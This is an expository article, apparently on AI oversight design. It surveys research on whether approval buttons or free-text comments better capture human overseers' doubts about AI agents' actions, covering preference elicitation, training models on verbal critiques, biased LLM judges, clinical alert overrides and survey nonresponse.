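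### A record of past warnings

To find out how much weight such warnings deserve, a company would have to record them before it knows the outcome. For each version of a model, testers would note whether it felt wrong and how confident they were, before seeing the other results. The company would also record those results, its decision and, some months later, whether a serious problem had appeared. Whoever judges whether a problem appeared should not know which versions the testers had warned about. The record has to include versions that nobody worried about, because otherwise the company can't tell whether warnings predict problems.

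The most useful cases would be those where every measurement looked good. If the versions testers had warned about then went wrong more often than the others, the testers were noticing something the measurements didn't capture.

Such a record is incomplete because a company that heeds a warning and withholds a model never learns what would have happened if it had released the model. A small trial with volunteers, or later tests on the withheld version, could fill part of the gap.

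Launches are also too rare to judge anybody's instincts by. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But its engineers created many candidate versions for the April update alone, and testers could rate a sample of them. A company that uses AI agents could collect cases much faster, because its overseers may answer hundreds of requests a week. If the approval form had a place for "something about this bothers me", the company could investigate a random sample of those requests, along with some that nobody flagged, and see how often the overseers' unease had a cause.

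## What AI systems learn when people may answer in their own words

A free-text box where overseers can write "something about this bothers me" is useful only if a person or program can act on what they write. Language models can now read such comments, ask follow-up questions and learn from the answers, so researchers can test how much the comments add.

### Five minutes to explain a preference

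Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early controlled comparison. In their approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person and then uses the answers to predict that person's decisions. They gave 388 people up to five minutes to convey what they wanted in one of three tasks: choosing online articles to read, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which strings of text look like e-mail addresses. Each person used one method:

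| Method | What the person did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (article task only) | Said whether existing articles were interesting | 61 |
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | 86 |
| Generated examples | Judged cases that the model invented | 80 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions from the model | 80 |
| Open questions | Answered questions from the model | 81 |

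Afterwards, everyone made decisions about new cases, and the language model GPT-4 tried to predict them. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The researchers measured how far each method raised this score above GPT-4's score without any information, and gave more credit to methods that raised it quickly.

In the article task, all three GATE methods improved predictions, and open questions did significantly better than labels. In the bread task, the GATE methods also did better than no information, but there were too few participants to tell whether they did better than written prompts. In the e-mail task, only generated examples were significantly better than no information, and written prompts made predictions slightly worse. That last result may be noise, but some people's written rules didn't match their decisions.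 One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu".

Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in all three tasks, although the difference was not significant in the task about stealing bread. People could answer these questions at any length, so the result is not evidence for restricted formats. When GPT-4 asked whether it was ethical to steal bread from a closed shop if you could afford to buy it, one person said no and explained that breaking in would damage the shop. Another person wanted to allow e-mail addresses with underscores but not plus signs. A field that accepted only "yes" or "no" would have lost both details. GATE compares ways of asking, so it can't show what people lose when their answers are restricted.

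The study shows a weakness of the blank text box. People who wrote prompts about articles rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered that rating to 3.9 after seeing new cases. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Answering the model's questions was generally no more demanding than writing a prompt. The participants were all English speakers in the United States. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

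### When comparisons beat open questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used the article task again, with about 40 people per method. In its system, a language model first lists ten features an article might have, such as being about science. A separate statistical model then estimates how much the person cares about each feature. It picks the pairwise comparison that should most reduce the uncertainty in these estimates, and the language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question.

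A language model predicted which articles people would choose far better after open questions than after comparisons. But the statistical model made the best predictions, even though it learned only from comparisons and could not read open answers. The language model may have made poor use of what people told it. One participant who had answered in a text box complained that the chatbot "did not seem to pick up on many parts of my input", and the transcripts supported the complaint.

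The test suited comparisons, because it consisted of 15 choices between two articles and nobody could reject both. Even so, the result points to a weakness of free text. When the researchers asked people to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings poorly predicted the same people's choices. If a developer wants to know exactly how much someone prefers science to politics, a series of well-chosen comparisons will probably work better than asking. An open question is more useful when the person cares about something outside the ten features, as the database engineer does with her audit.

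### Training a model on critiques

In both experiments, the system used people's answers to predict their later choices. A developer may also want to change the model itself, so that an overseer doesn't have to repeat a comment. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed two ways to do this. In both, the model first answers a request, then reads a critic's comment on its answer and tries again. The second answer is often better, but the training aims to improve the first, since users rarely want to write a critique before they get a good result.

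The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give the improved answer straight away. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a table, a critic writes that another department may need it, and the agent's second plan includes asking that department. Training then shows the agent only the original request and makes the second plan more likely. How strongly it does so depends on

advantage = score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

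and each update to the model follows

advantage × ∇ log π(second answer | original request)

where π is the probability that the model gives that answer and ∇ is the direction of change that raises it fastest.

If two of eight first answers are right, their average score is 0.25, so a correct second answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Many training methods would subtract the average of the second answers instead. With that method, if the critiques worked so well that all eight second answers were right, each advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing.

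The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn a good score:

objective = expected score − λ × average of [−log p(critique | request, answer)]

The term in square brackets is large when the model did not predict the critique, and λ sets the term's weight. To predict "another department may need this table", a model has to recognise the kind of plan that attracts that comment. Learning to predict critiques therefore makes failed answers useful. If only one answer in a hundred is right, a model that learns from scores alone needs on the order of a hundred attempts to get a reliable signal, but a critic can say something informative about every attempt.

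Song and colleagues tested both methods on logic puzzles, mathematics and story writing. The results below are for first answers, without any critique:

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Critiques shown, but only scores trained on | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
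| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

In most of these tasks, showing the model critiques during training did little to improve its first answers unless the training objective also used the critiques. The gains were much smaller in mathematics than in the puzzles.

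The researchers also replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. This result is consistent with the limit on how many bits a label can carry.

### Training without a score

Both of Song's methods still need a score for every answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the score from the training objective in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They argue that a score discards much of what a comment contains.

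Their method shows the model a request together with a comment, and trains it to produce the answer that received the comment. The model gradually learns which answers attract which comments. Later, a developer can put a favourable comment in front of a new request, and the model writes the sort of answer that would earn it. In theory, the trained model follows

p(answer | request, comment) ∝ p₀(answer | request) × p(comment | request, answer)

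where p₀ describes the model before training.

In an invented example, an agent asks finance before deleting a table 10% of the time. Overseers write "good that you checked first" about 60% of the plans that ask and, by mistake, about 2% of the plans that don't. With this comment in front of the request, the agent will ask finance with probability

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 77%

The developer doesn't have to decide how many points asking finance is worth, but the calculation works only if overseers have written such comments often enough for the model to learn from them.

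After a first round of training, the model averaged 28.8% on five mathematics tests, up from 27.0%. In a second stage, it answered requests that began with favourable comments and received new comments on those answers. This raised the average to 38.7%, practically equal to the 38.4% reached by a standard method that trained on scores from the same critic. The model had clearly learned what the comments meant, because on one test it solved 68.5% of the problems when given a favourable comment first and 17.1% when given a comment that called the answer incoherent.

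The researchers still used scores to decide which comments counted as favourable, and they picked the first set of training answers partly by whether they were correct. An overseer's "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" would be hard to sort this way.

When the comments praised conciseness, the answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, probably because short answers attracted more praise for being short. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by removing comments about length.

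Critiques helped much more in Song's experiments than in Luo's. One possible reason is that Song's critic pointed out particular mistakes, which the model could then correct, while Luo's comments were often general verdicts such as "correct and clear". The two teams used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Who wrote the comments

Language models wrote the comments in both studies. Song's critic was Qwen3-235B, which commented on the work of a model about one-thirtieth its size, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model being better at the puzzles. Luo's critic was GPT-5-nano, which the researchers asked to write one comment in the style of an ordinary user and another in the style of a professional reviewer. In a smaller version of the experiment, training on the reviewer-style comments gave an average of 35.3%, compared with 32.8% for the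 user-style comments.

Even rough comments can help. But a model that imitates a casual user comments on every answer, while a human overseer might skip some because they are tired or worried about annoying a manager. These experiments show that a model can learn from informative text, but they don't measure how often a human overseer would supply it.

People may write much less than models do. *ProCompNav* (2026) presents a robot navigation system that asks questions when a person's description of an object is ambiguous. In a test with 20 people, 89.1% of the open answers in Korean were three words or shorter, while a language model playing a user wrote lengthy ones. All 20 people preferred yes-or-no questions, which took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer, compared with 9.25 seconds for open ones. Three words are often enough to identify a chair. They might also be enough for an overseer's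 instruction, such as "ask finance first", but only if she already knows what she wants to say.

### Complaints from real conversations

Chatbot users often say what is wrong with an answer without being asked, in messages such as "no, I meant the other file". Developers can collect these complaints without a form, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them hard to use. Training on them improved a model's results on one test but not on a harder one. When a strong model used the complaints to rewrite weaker models' answers, the results were not necessarily better than when it answered from scratch.

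Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints are valuable and that the usual way of testing them is at fault. They first took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant errors in them. In one example, the original command would have deleted inactive accounts from a database, and the altered version would have deleted every account. The same model also wrote complaints about each error at three levels of detail. A small model (Qwen3-8B) and a large one (Gemini 3 Flash, which had also planted the errors) then tried to improve the faulty answers.

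| What the complaint contained | Errors the large model fixed | Errors the small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is roughly what a reject button conveys. Compared with that, explaining how to fix the error let the small model correct another 21% of the answers and the large model another 6%. Better models gain less because they find more of the errors themselves. However, the complaints came from the model that had planted the errors, so they were always correct and relevant. The researchers tested the two middle levels on a smaller sample.

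They then used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the small model in 53% and 26%. These figures are less certain because they used a language model to judge whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on the real conversations its judgments matched a human annotator's only weakly (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for the planted errors). Dealing with a complaint is also easier for a model that has been given it, and following the user's request improves the response only if the user was right.

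The sample also left out many objections that depend on context. Before the test, a model filtered out complaints that would not apply to everyone who made the same request, keeping only 47.9% of them. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan, the filter would have removed that feedback. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve a model for all its users. But the filter would also have removed the engineer's complaint about the audit, because it concerns one company and one table.

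### A judge that preferred the worse answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested the revised answers as many developers do, by asking a stronger model to judge them. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the original request and two revisions, one made with the complaint and one without, and asked which was better. For the large model's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the version made without the complaint 37.8% of the time and the version made with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. It also favoured the versions made without complaints in both sets of real conversations. It favoured the versions made with complaints only for the small model's revisions of planted errors.

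This need not be a mistake if both versions had fixed the problem. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the version made with the complaint had fixed it and the other version had not. The judge picked the corrected answer this often:

| | Large model's revisions | Small model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | 34% | 54% |

One likely cause is that the judge overlooks the same errors as the model that revised the answer. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it picked the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without complaints also contained more stylistic changes, such as tidier formatting, and the judges seemed to favour those changes.

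A test of whether a comment box is worth having can mislead if the judge sees only the original request. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up a database, then comments "ask finance first", and the agent changes its plan. The judge may prefer the plan without the extra step, because it looks quicker and the request doesn't mention an audit. If the developer runs a thousand such tests, the comments may appear to make the agent worse. These tests are least able to measure the value of the most useful comments, because those comments contain information that neither the agent nor the judge had.

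A better test would give the judge the overseer's comment or check what later happened to the records. But a judge that sees the comment may reward any plan that follows it, even if the overseer was mistaken.

This bias may partly explain the earlier negative result, since those researchers also used a model to compare answers. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model on the complaints. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but this has not yet been tested.

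### Turning a comment back into a number

Developers who want to keep their existing training methods can convert comments into scores. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a judge writes down what an answer lacks. A program then turns the answer and the comment into two long lists of numbers, S₁ and S₂, that represent their meanings, and the rating is the cosine similarity of the two:

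rating = (S₁ · S₂) / (‖S₁‖ ‖S₂‖)

The rating is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A comment about something the answer left out should differ from the answer in meaning, so a low rating is meant to indicate a large omission. If the judge finds nothing missing, the answer gets a 1.

With ordinary ratings from 1 to 10, 42.78% of the pairs of answers tied, mostly because the judge gave nearly everything a 7, 8 or 9. With the new ratings, only 2.00% did. A tie gives this kind of training nothing to learn from, so fewer ties should help. But random numbers would rarely tie either, and the important question is whether the ratings put the better answer first. Another model compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model:

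| Ratings used in training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.9% |
| From 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| *What Is Missing*, judge updated during training | 51.3% |
| *What Is Missing*, fixed judge | 52.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The judge that wrote the comments was a copy of the model being trained, and Stranges and Yang leave tests with human judges to future work.

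The formula is also open to doubt because it measures how closely the comment's subject matches the answer's, not how serious the omission is. A plan to delete the customer table might get a fairly high rating if the comment is "You didn't check whether the customer table is needed for an audit", since both are about the customer table. The same plan might get a low rating if the comment is "You forgot to say good morning", which has little in common with it.

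The training method then uses only the order of the ratings, so the audit is lost from the data, just as it would be with a pairwise comparison. The developer still has a written reason for each rating and can look up why an answer got a low one, which would be useful even if the trained model were no better.

### Comments from people with paralysis

For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), Shankar, Ding and Gao asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while helping to prepare a meal. The participants watched videos of the robot and, in varying order, filled in a questionnaire, chose between pairs of robot settings, and commented freely by speaking or typing.

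| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All of it |

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, with an average of 73. Participants rated free comments as much less demanding than the comparisons on every measure, including mental effort, physical effort and frustration. Comments differed less from the questionnaire, taking two minutes longer but requiring less mental and physical effort. Average ratings for overall effort and frustration were slightly worse for comments than for the questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to one participant who was already exhausted from the comparisons.

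The comparisons were unlikely to do well. Eighteen settings make 153 possible pairs, but someone with perfectly consistent preferences could rank them with 54 well-chosen comparisons. Shankar and colleagues wanted every pair because people's preferences can depend on the combination: someone may like a fast robot and a quiet robot but be startled by one that is both. They think even efficient methods of choosing pairs would be too demanding for people with severe impairments.

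A language model then turned the comments into rules for the robot. "That scared me, it's too fast!" could mean that the robot should move slowly all the time or only near the person. In early trials, translating such remarks straight into rules caused serious logical errors. The researchers had the model first work out the person's physical and psychological needs, using a framework from occupational therapy, and note a reason for each preference.

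Two experts traced all 42 of the resulting preferences into the robot's rules and found no errors. Three occupational therapists rated the rules as safe and faithful to what the participants had said, and the participants themselves mostly approved of them. These results are encouraging, but the experts checked only the last step, from the model's list of preferences to the rules, so they would not have found a concern that the model had left off the list. The study shows that commenting was easier than comparing, but Shankar and colleagues did not compare the robot's final behaviour across the three methods, so it does not show whether commenting produced a better robot.

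The comments also ended up in a structured format, as rules that could set only the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it gave notifications. Someone who worried that the robot might knock over a hot pan could say so, but the closest available rule would be to slow the robot down.

### Noise and wrong critiques

A comment can be mistaken, as well as incomplete or ambiguous. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model that sees critiques during training may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Some early methods left the critique out of training and kept only the corrected answer, but this also discarded the reason for the correction.

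The danger is greatest when a comment is confident and false. If an engineer confuses two tables and writes "finance has approved this", an agent that trusts her may delete the wrong one. Clicking an "allow" button would have led to the same deletion, but the agent would not have learned a false reason for it.

Answers given with buttons can also be ambiguous. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two-way choices as ambiguous and noisy, so it uses freeform preferences instead.

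### The missing count of lost objections

None of these experiments measured how many objections a mandatory format removes. Li and Handa measured how well a system predicted people's choices. Song and Luo measured performance on tasks where a model supplied the criticism. Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closer by varying how much a complaint revealed, but they started from complaints that a user or a model had already made. Their data would therefore omit any objection that someone held but could not enter.

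Shankar and colleagues may already have the material for a first count of the concerns a questionnaire leaves out, because the same ten people filled in a questionnaire and commented freely on the same robot. Somebody could list the concerns in each person's comments and check which ones the questionnaire let them report. Ten people are too few for a reliable rate, and the videos showed a simple task with little at stake. A researcher could do the same for approval prompts by asking a sample of overseers, right after they press a button, whether they would have told a colleague anything else.

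## How to combine required fields with free text

A company can use both buttons and comments, but it has to decide which comes first, who fills in the fields and which of them its software acts on.

### One payment in three designs

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills asks an accounts manager to approve a payment of £18,400 to a regular supplier. Last week the supplier e-mailed new bank details. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send such e-mails in a supplier's name. The manager thinks, "This is probably fine, but the new bank details bother me."

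The company could give her only "approve" and "reject", or add an optional comment box. It could also let her write first and have a language model fill in a short form, which she then corrects or confirms. If she leans towards approving, the records might look like this:

| | Buttons only | Buttons with optional comment | Free text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve | Approve | Hold |
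| Concern | No field | No field | Supplier's bank details have changed |
| How sure she is | No field | No field | Payment is probably fine |
| What would settle it | No field | No field | Missing, so the model asks her |
| Her own words | None | The whole sentence, if she types it | The whole sentence |
| The money | Leaves at once | Leaves at once | Waits for a check |

When a form has only buttons, a manager who approves a payment despite doubts leaves the same record as one who had no doubts. If she rejects the payment instead, the record suggests that something was wrong with the invoice.

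The comment box records her sentence, but the payment software acts on the button, so the money may be gone before anybody reads the comment. The company could hold every approved payment that has a comment until someone reads the comment. But managers would soon notice that comments delay payments, and those in a hurry would stop writing them.

Writing first works best in this example, but partly because the form has a "hold" option. A third button would stop the payment just as well, and the manager would only have to click once. Her sentence adds the reason for the hold, so whoever picks up the case knows to phone the supplier on its old number. The model can also fill in the form incorrectly. It might treat "probably fine" as an approval and record the bank details as a minor remark. The manager would have to notice the mistake, but she may confirm the form as automatically as people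 approve an agent's commands.

### Adding the structure later

Frank Shipman, who with Catherine Marshall described why people resist formal input, proposed a broader version of this idea called incremental formalization. People first enter information in whatever form comes naturally. The software keeps the original text and suggests structure, such as a category or a link to another record, which people can accept, change or ignore.

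In the payment example, the system would store the manager's sentence on Monday with one required field, the decision to hold the payment. On Tuesday, after phoning the supplier, she could record whether the new bank details were genuine. In December, an auditor might find eleven similar comments and create a category for changed bank details, which nobody had thought of when the manager wrote hers.

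This avoids two of the problems that Shipman and Marshall describe, mental overhead and premature structure. But software cannot act on an empty field. The agent needs a decision on Monday about whether to pay, so that field must stay required. People may also never come back to add the rest.

If that happens, the original words are still there for someone else to use. Researchers could count pneumonia cases in the German stroke registry only because it had kept the staff's notes.

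### Confirming a reason the system suggests

A system can also record a person's choice with a button and then suggest a reason for it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested this in *From Weights to Words* (2026) with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films.

Before the experiment, a language model wrote reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condensed those reasons into ten dimensions for each topic. The dimensions included privacy, efficiency and social harmony for dilemmas, and humour and emotional depth for films. The system then estimated where every option stood on each dimension.

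Each participant made 20 choices. After every choice, one group saw three statements about what that choice implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could keep or remove each one. A second group could change the strength of each statement on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". A third group saw no statements.

The system used a version of the Bradley–Terry model with one weight for each dimension. If u is the list of differences between two options on the ten dimensions, and θ is the list of a person's weights, the probability of choosing the first option is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·u)). The system looked for the weights that minimise

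−Σ log P(each choice) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights explain the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights from becoming too large. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights that the person's edited statements imply, and μ sets how strongly. Suppose the system suggests four times that someone values privacy, each time with a strength of 0.6, and the person keeps three of these statements and removes one. Before a final rescaling, the entry for privacy in θ̄ is (3 × 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.45.

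The researchers measured how much each step improved predictions of choices that the model had not seen, in percentage points:

| Step | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Also letting people change a statement's strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

So the largest gain required no extra work from the participants. Their edits helped most when the system had only a few choices to work from, and helped less as the number of choices grew. The researchers picked the model's settings after the experiment, but tested them on participants whose data they had not used to pick them.

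People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, but it predicted their choices no better. A manager's approval of a form a model filled in is therefore weak evidence that the form is correct.

Participants could not add their own reasons. If the accounts manager saw "You value speed" and "You value good relations with suppliers", she could remove both, but she couldn't mention the bank details.

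### Project NARRATE

At Singapore General Hospital, nursing supervisors who investigate falls and medication errors used to type their reports as free text. In Project NARRATE, they could describe the incident aloud, guided by prompts from a World Health Organization list of what a report should cover. An AI scribe, which combines speech recognition with a language model, then drafted a report under four headings: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Where the supervisor had left out something important, the draft showed a marker. She had to check the draft and fill the gaps before submitting it.

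In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 75 reports from before the change with 75 that supervisors wrote with the scribe. Two reviewers scored nine items from 0 to 2 without knowing which method had produced each report.

| | Typed reports | Reports with the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 11.81 | 13.61 |
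| What happened (average per item) | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Why it happened (average per item) | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| What staff did about it (average per item) | 1.27 | 1.43 |

The new reports were no longer than the old ones. They improved most in explaining causes, which care-home staff in Australia had also tended to leave out of their free text. Because reviewers might have recognised the new headings, the researchers turned 60 of the reports into plain paragraphs and had them scored again. The new reports still scored higher for completeness, but no longer scored significantly higher for fairness or internal consistency.

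The design cannot show how much of the improvement came from the scribe. Supervisors chose whether to use it, and recorded doing so for only about 40% of eligible reports. Those who chose it may already have been more careful writers, and no supervisor contributed reports to both groups. Teo and colleagues could not compare scribe users with supervisors who typed their reports in the same months, because the record of who had used the scribe was incomplete. The prompts and the reviewers' checklist also came from the same WHO guidance, which may have favoured the scribe. Even if the whole process works, the study can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the markers or the supervisors' editing.

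The scribe kept no recordings, so nobody could check the reports against what the supervisors had said. If a supervisor said, "I think the ward was short of staff that night, but I'm not certain," and the draft left this out, the report could still score highly if it gave another cause. Reports made with the scribe also varied less in quality, and Teo and colleagues warn that standardised reports may lose unusual but useful details. Keeping a transcript would allow a check, though some staff might then speak less freely about their colleagues.

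### Who leaves the box empty

Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from the center's online surveys and found that, on average, about 18% of people skipped each one, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. The rate was 3% when Democrats were asked whom they wanted as their presidential candidate, and 52% when people were asked whether any other measures would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and White people. The hardest questions typically had three times the nonresponse rate of the easiest.

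The question left blank most often resembles the "Any other concerns?" box at the end of many forms. Some people probably skipped it because they had nothing to add, and others because they didn't want to think about it. If an approval form has a box like this, a required choice between "no concerns" and "I have a concern but no time to explain" would help show who left the box blank despite having a concern.

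Skipping also varies between groups. In a separate analysis of 30 questions, Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) found that women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults, and people with less formal education were less likely to answer. Nonresponse was typically 15% on phones and tablets and 11% on computers. People also wrote less on phones, averaging 80 characters compared with 113 on computers.

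These differences are often modest, and paid overseers may behave differently from survey respondents. But a developer who learns mainly from comments will hear more from an engineer at a desk than from a manager who approves payments on her phone.

### What happens when a reason is compulsory

Requiring a reason prevents blank answers, but hospital records suggest that it works badly when people are asked constantly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined the warnings shown when staff at two Saudi hospitals ordered medicines. Over two and a half years, staff overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million warnings. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a list and were then invited to type one.

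| What staff entered | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| Another listed reason | 17.9% |
| "Other" | 0.8% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

About two-thirds of the typed entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Staff had some reason to be impatient. Almost 80% of the warnings concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths for a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, but they approved only 16 of the 37 overrides of warnings about new drug allergies. An entry such as "physician approved override" would not help anyone identify the other 21.

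Comments may be more informative when a warning is about one decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a prompt to treat high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times and left 98 comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation, and others explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that the prompt disrupted their work. The hospitals and prompts differed too much to show that fewer warnings lead to better comments, but these comments identified problems the designers could fix.

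Somebody still has to read the free-text comments. At Partners HealthCare in the United States, staff had described faults in five alerts, but the hospital group found them only because a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice the comments, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues went on to study such comments as a deliberate way to detect faults.

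Sometimes the person who needs to read an entry cannot see it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some reasons for overriding a warning left the matter to someone else, although other users often could not see the reason. The same would happen if the accounts manager wrote "ask the treasurer first" in a box that only the software team could open.

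### What models lose when they sort comments

A company with thousands of comments will probably use a language model to sort them. Models are good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes something, but less consistent at identifying why. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models identified support or opposition correctly in 91–96% of a test sample. When choosing a comment's main argument from 17 categories, they matched the researchers' choice 41–70% of the time.

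When two models label the same comment differently, both labels can be reasonable. For example, a convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would leave perishable food to spoil and that the shop had other customers to serve. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "Inventory waste". A form with room for only one main argument would leave out either the burden on the store or the wasted food.

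The four models agreed on the argument in 1.4% of the comments without the fixed list and in 29.9% with it. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid much of the disagreement without resolving it. They recommend keeping every model's label and sending a person the comments on which the models disagree. With the list, a person would have had to read 266 comments, about a fifth of the total, on which the models gave at least three different arguments or disagreed about support. This review would miss any mistake that all four models made.

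Comments are also hard to compare over time. Labels varied more between models than they did when the researchers reworded one model's instructions. If a company switches models, it may think its overseers have new concerns when only the labelling has changed.

Summaries can lose minority views. In 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models' summaries of opinions about tariffs and about AI, with 1,000 people answering each question. The summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002. The gaps are small, and the model that measured them agreed only moderately with human judgements. But the researchers' explanation is relevant to overseers. People who felt they were in the minority often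 expressed their opinions less confidently ("I'm not sure"), which may have made those opinions easier to overlook.

Other evidence suggests that models drop words like "probably". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, although the effect depended on how the researchers prepared the text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared summaries of medical articles by language models and by human experts. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a claim broader than a cautious report of the findings would make. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made such claims more common in summaries of abstracts. The Claude models' summaries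 did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so a company should test the model it uses.

Letting a model write the original objection carries a similar risk. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments by people and by language models on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of the people's. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. A model might turn "a fake supplier caught us out like this two years ago" into a general remark about payment controls.

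### Matching the remedy to the loss

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reason field on refusals | The format has no room | Hospitals use similar fields, but frequent warnings produced mostly empty or vague answers |
| Residual option, such as "other" | The listed options redirect the answer | Survey experiments found that it recovers only part of what a list leaves out |
| Follow-up question | The person cannot yet state the concern | Experiments on predicting people's choices, but not on approval prompts |
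| Keeping the original words | The system misreads the answer | A proposal whose effect on decisions is unmeasured |
| A named person who must answer objections | Nobody uses the answer | A legal duty for US agencies, but only a proposal for AI oversight |

A reason field that appears only on refusals would not have helped the accounts manager, because she was inclined to approve. Doubts about an approval are also more urgent, because the action then goes ahead. The field should therefore be available whichever button she presses.

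"Other" might not help her either, because she would still have to decide that her worry was worth explaining. A "hold" button would let her pause the payment without making that decision. A company could test the button with a split ballot and count how many held payments turned out to have a problem.

A language model could then help her work out what is wrong by asking a follow-up question, such as "What would make you comfortable with sending this?" Follow-up questions worked well for Li and colleagues. The model should ask only after she has chosen "hold" or expressed a doubt, because asking after every approval would soon produce entries like "CCCC".

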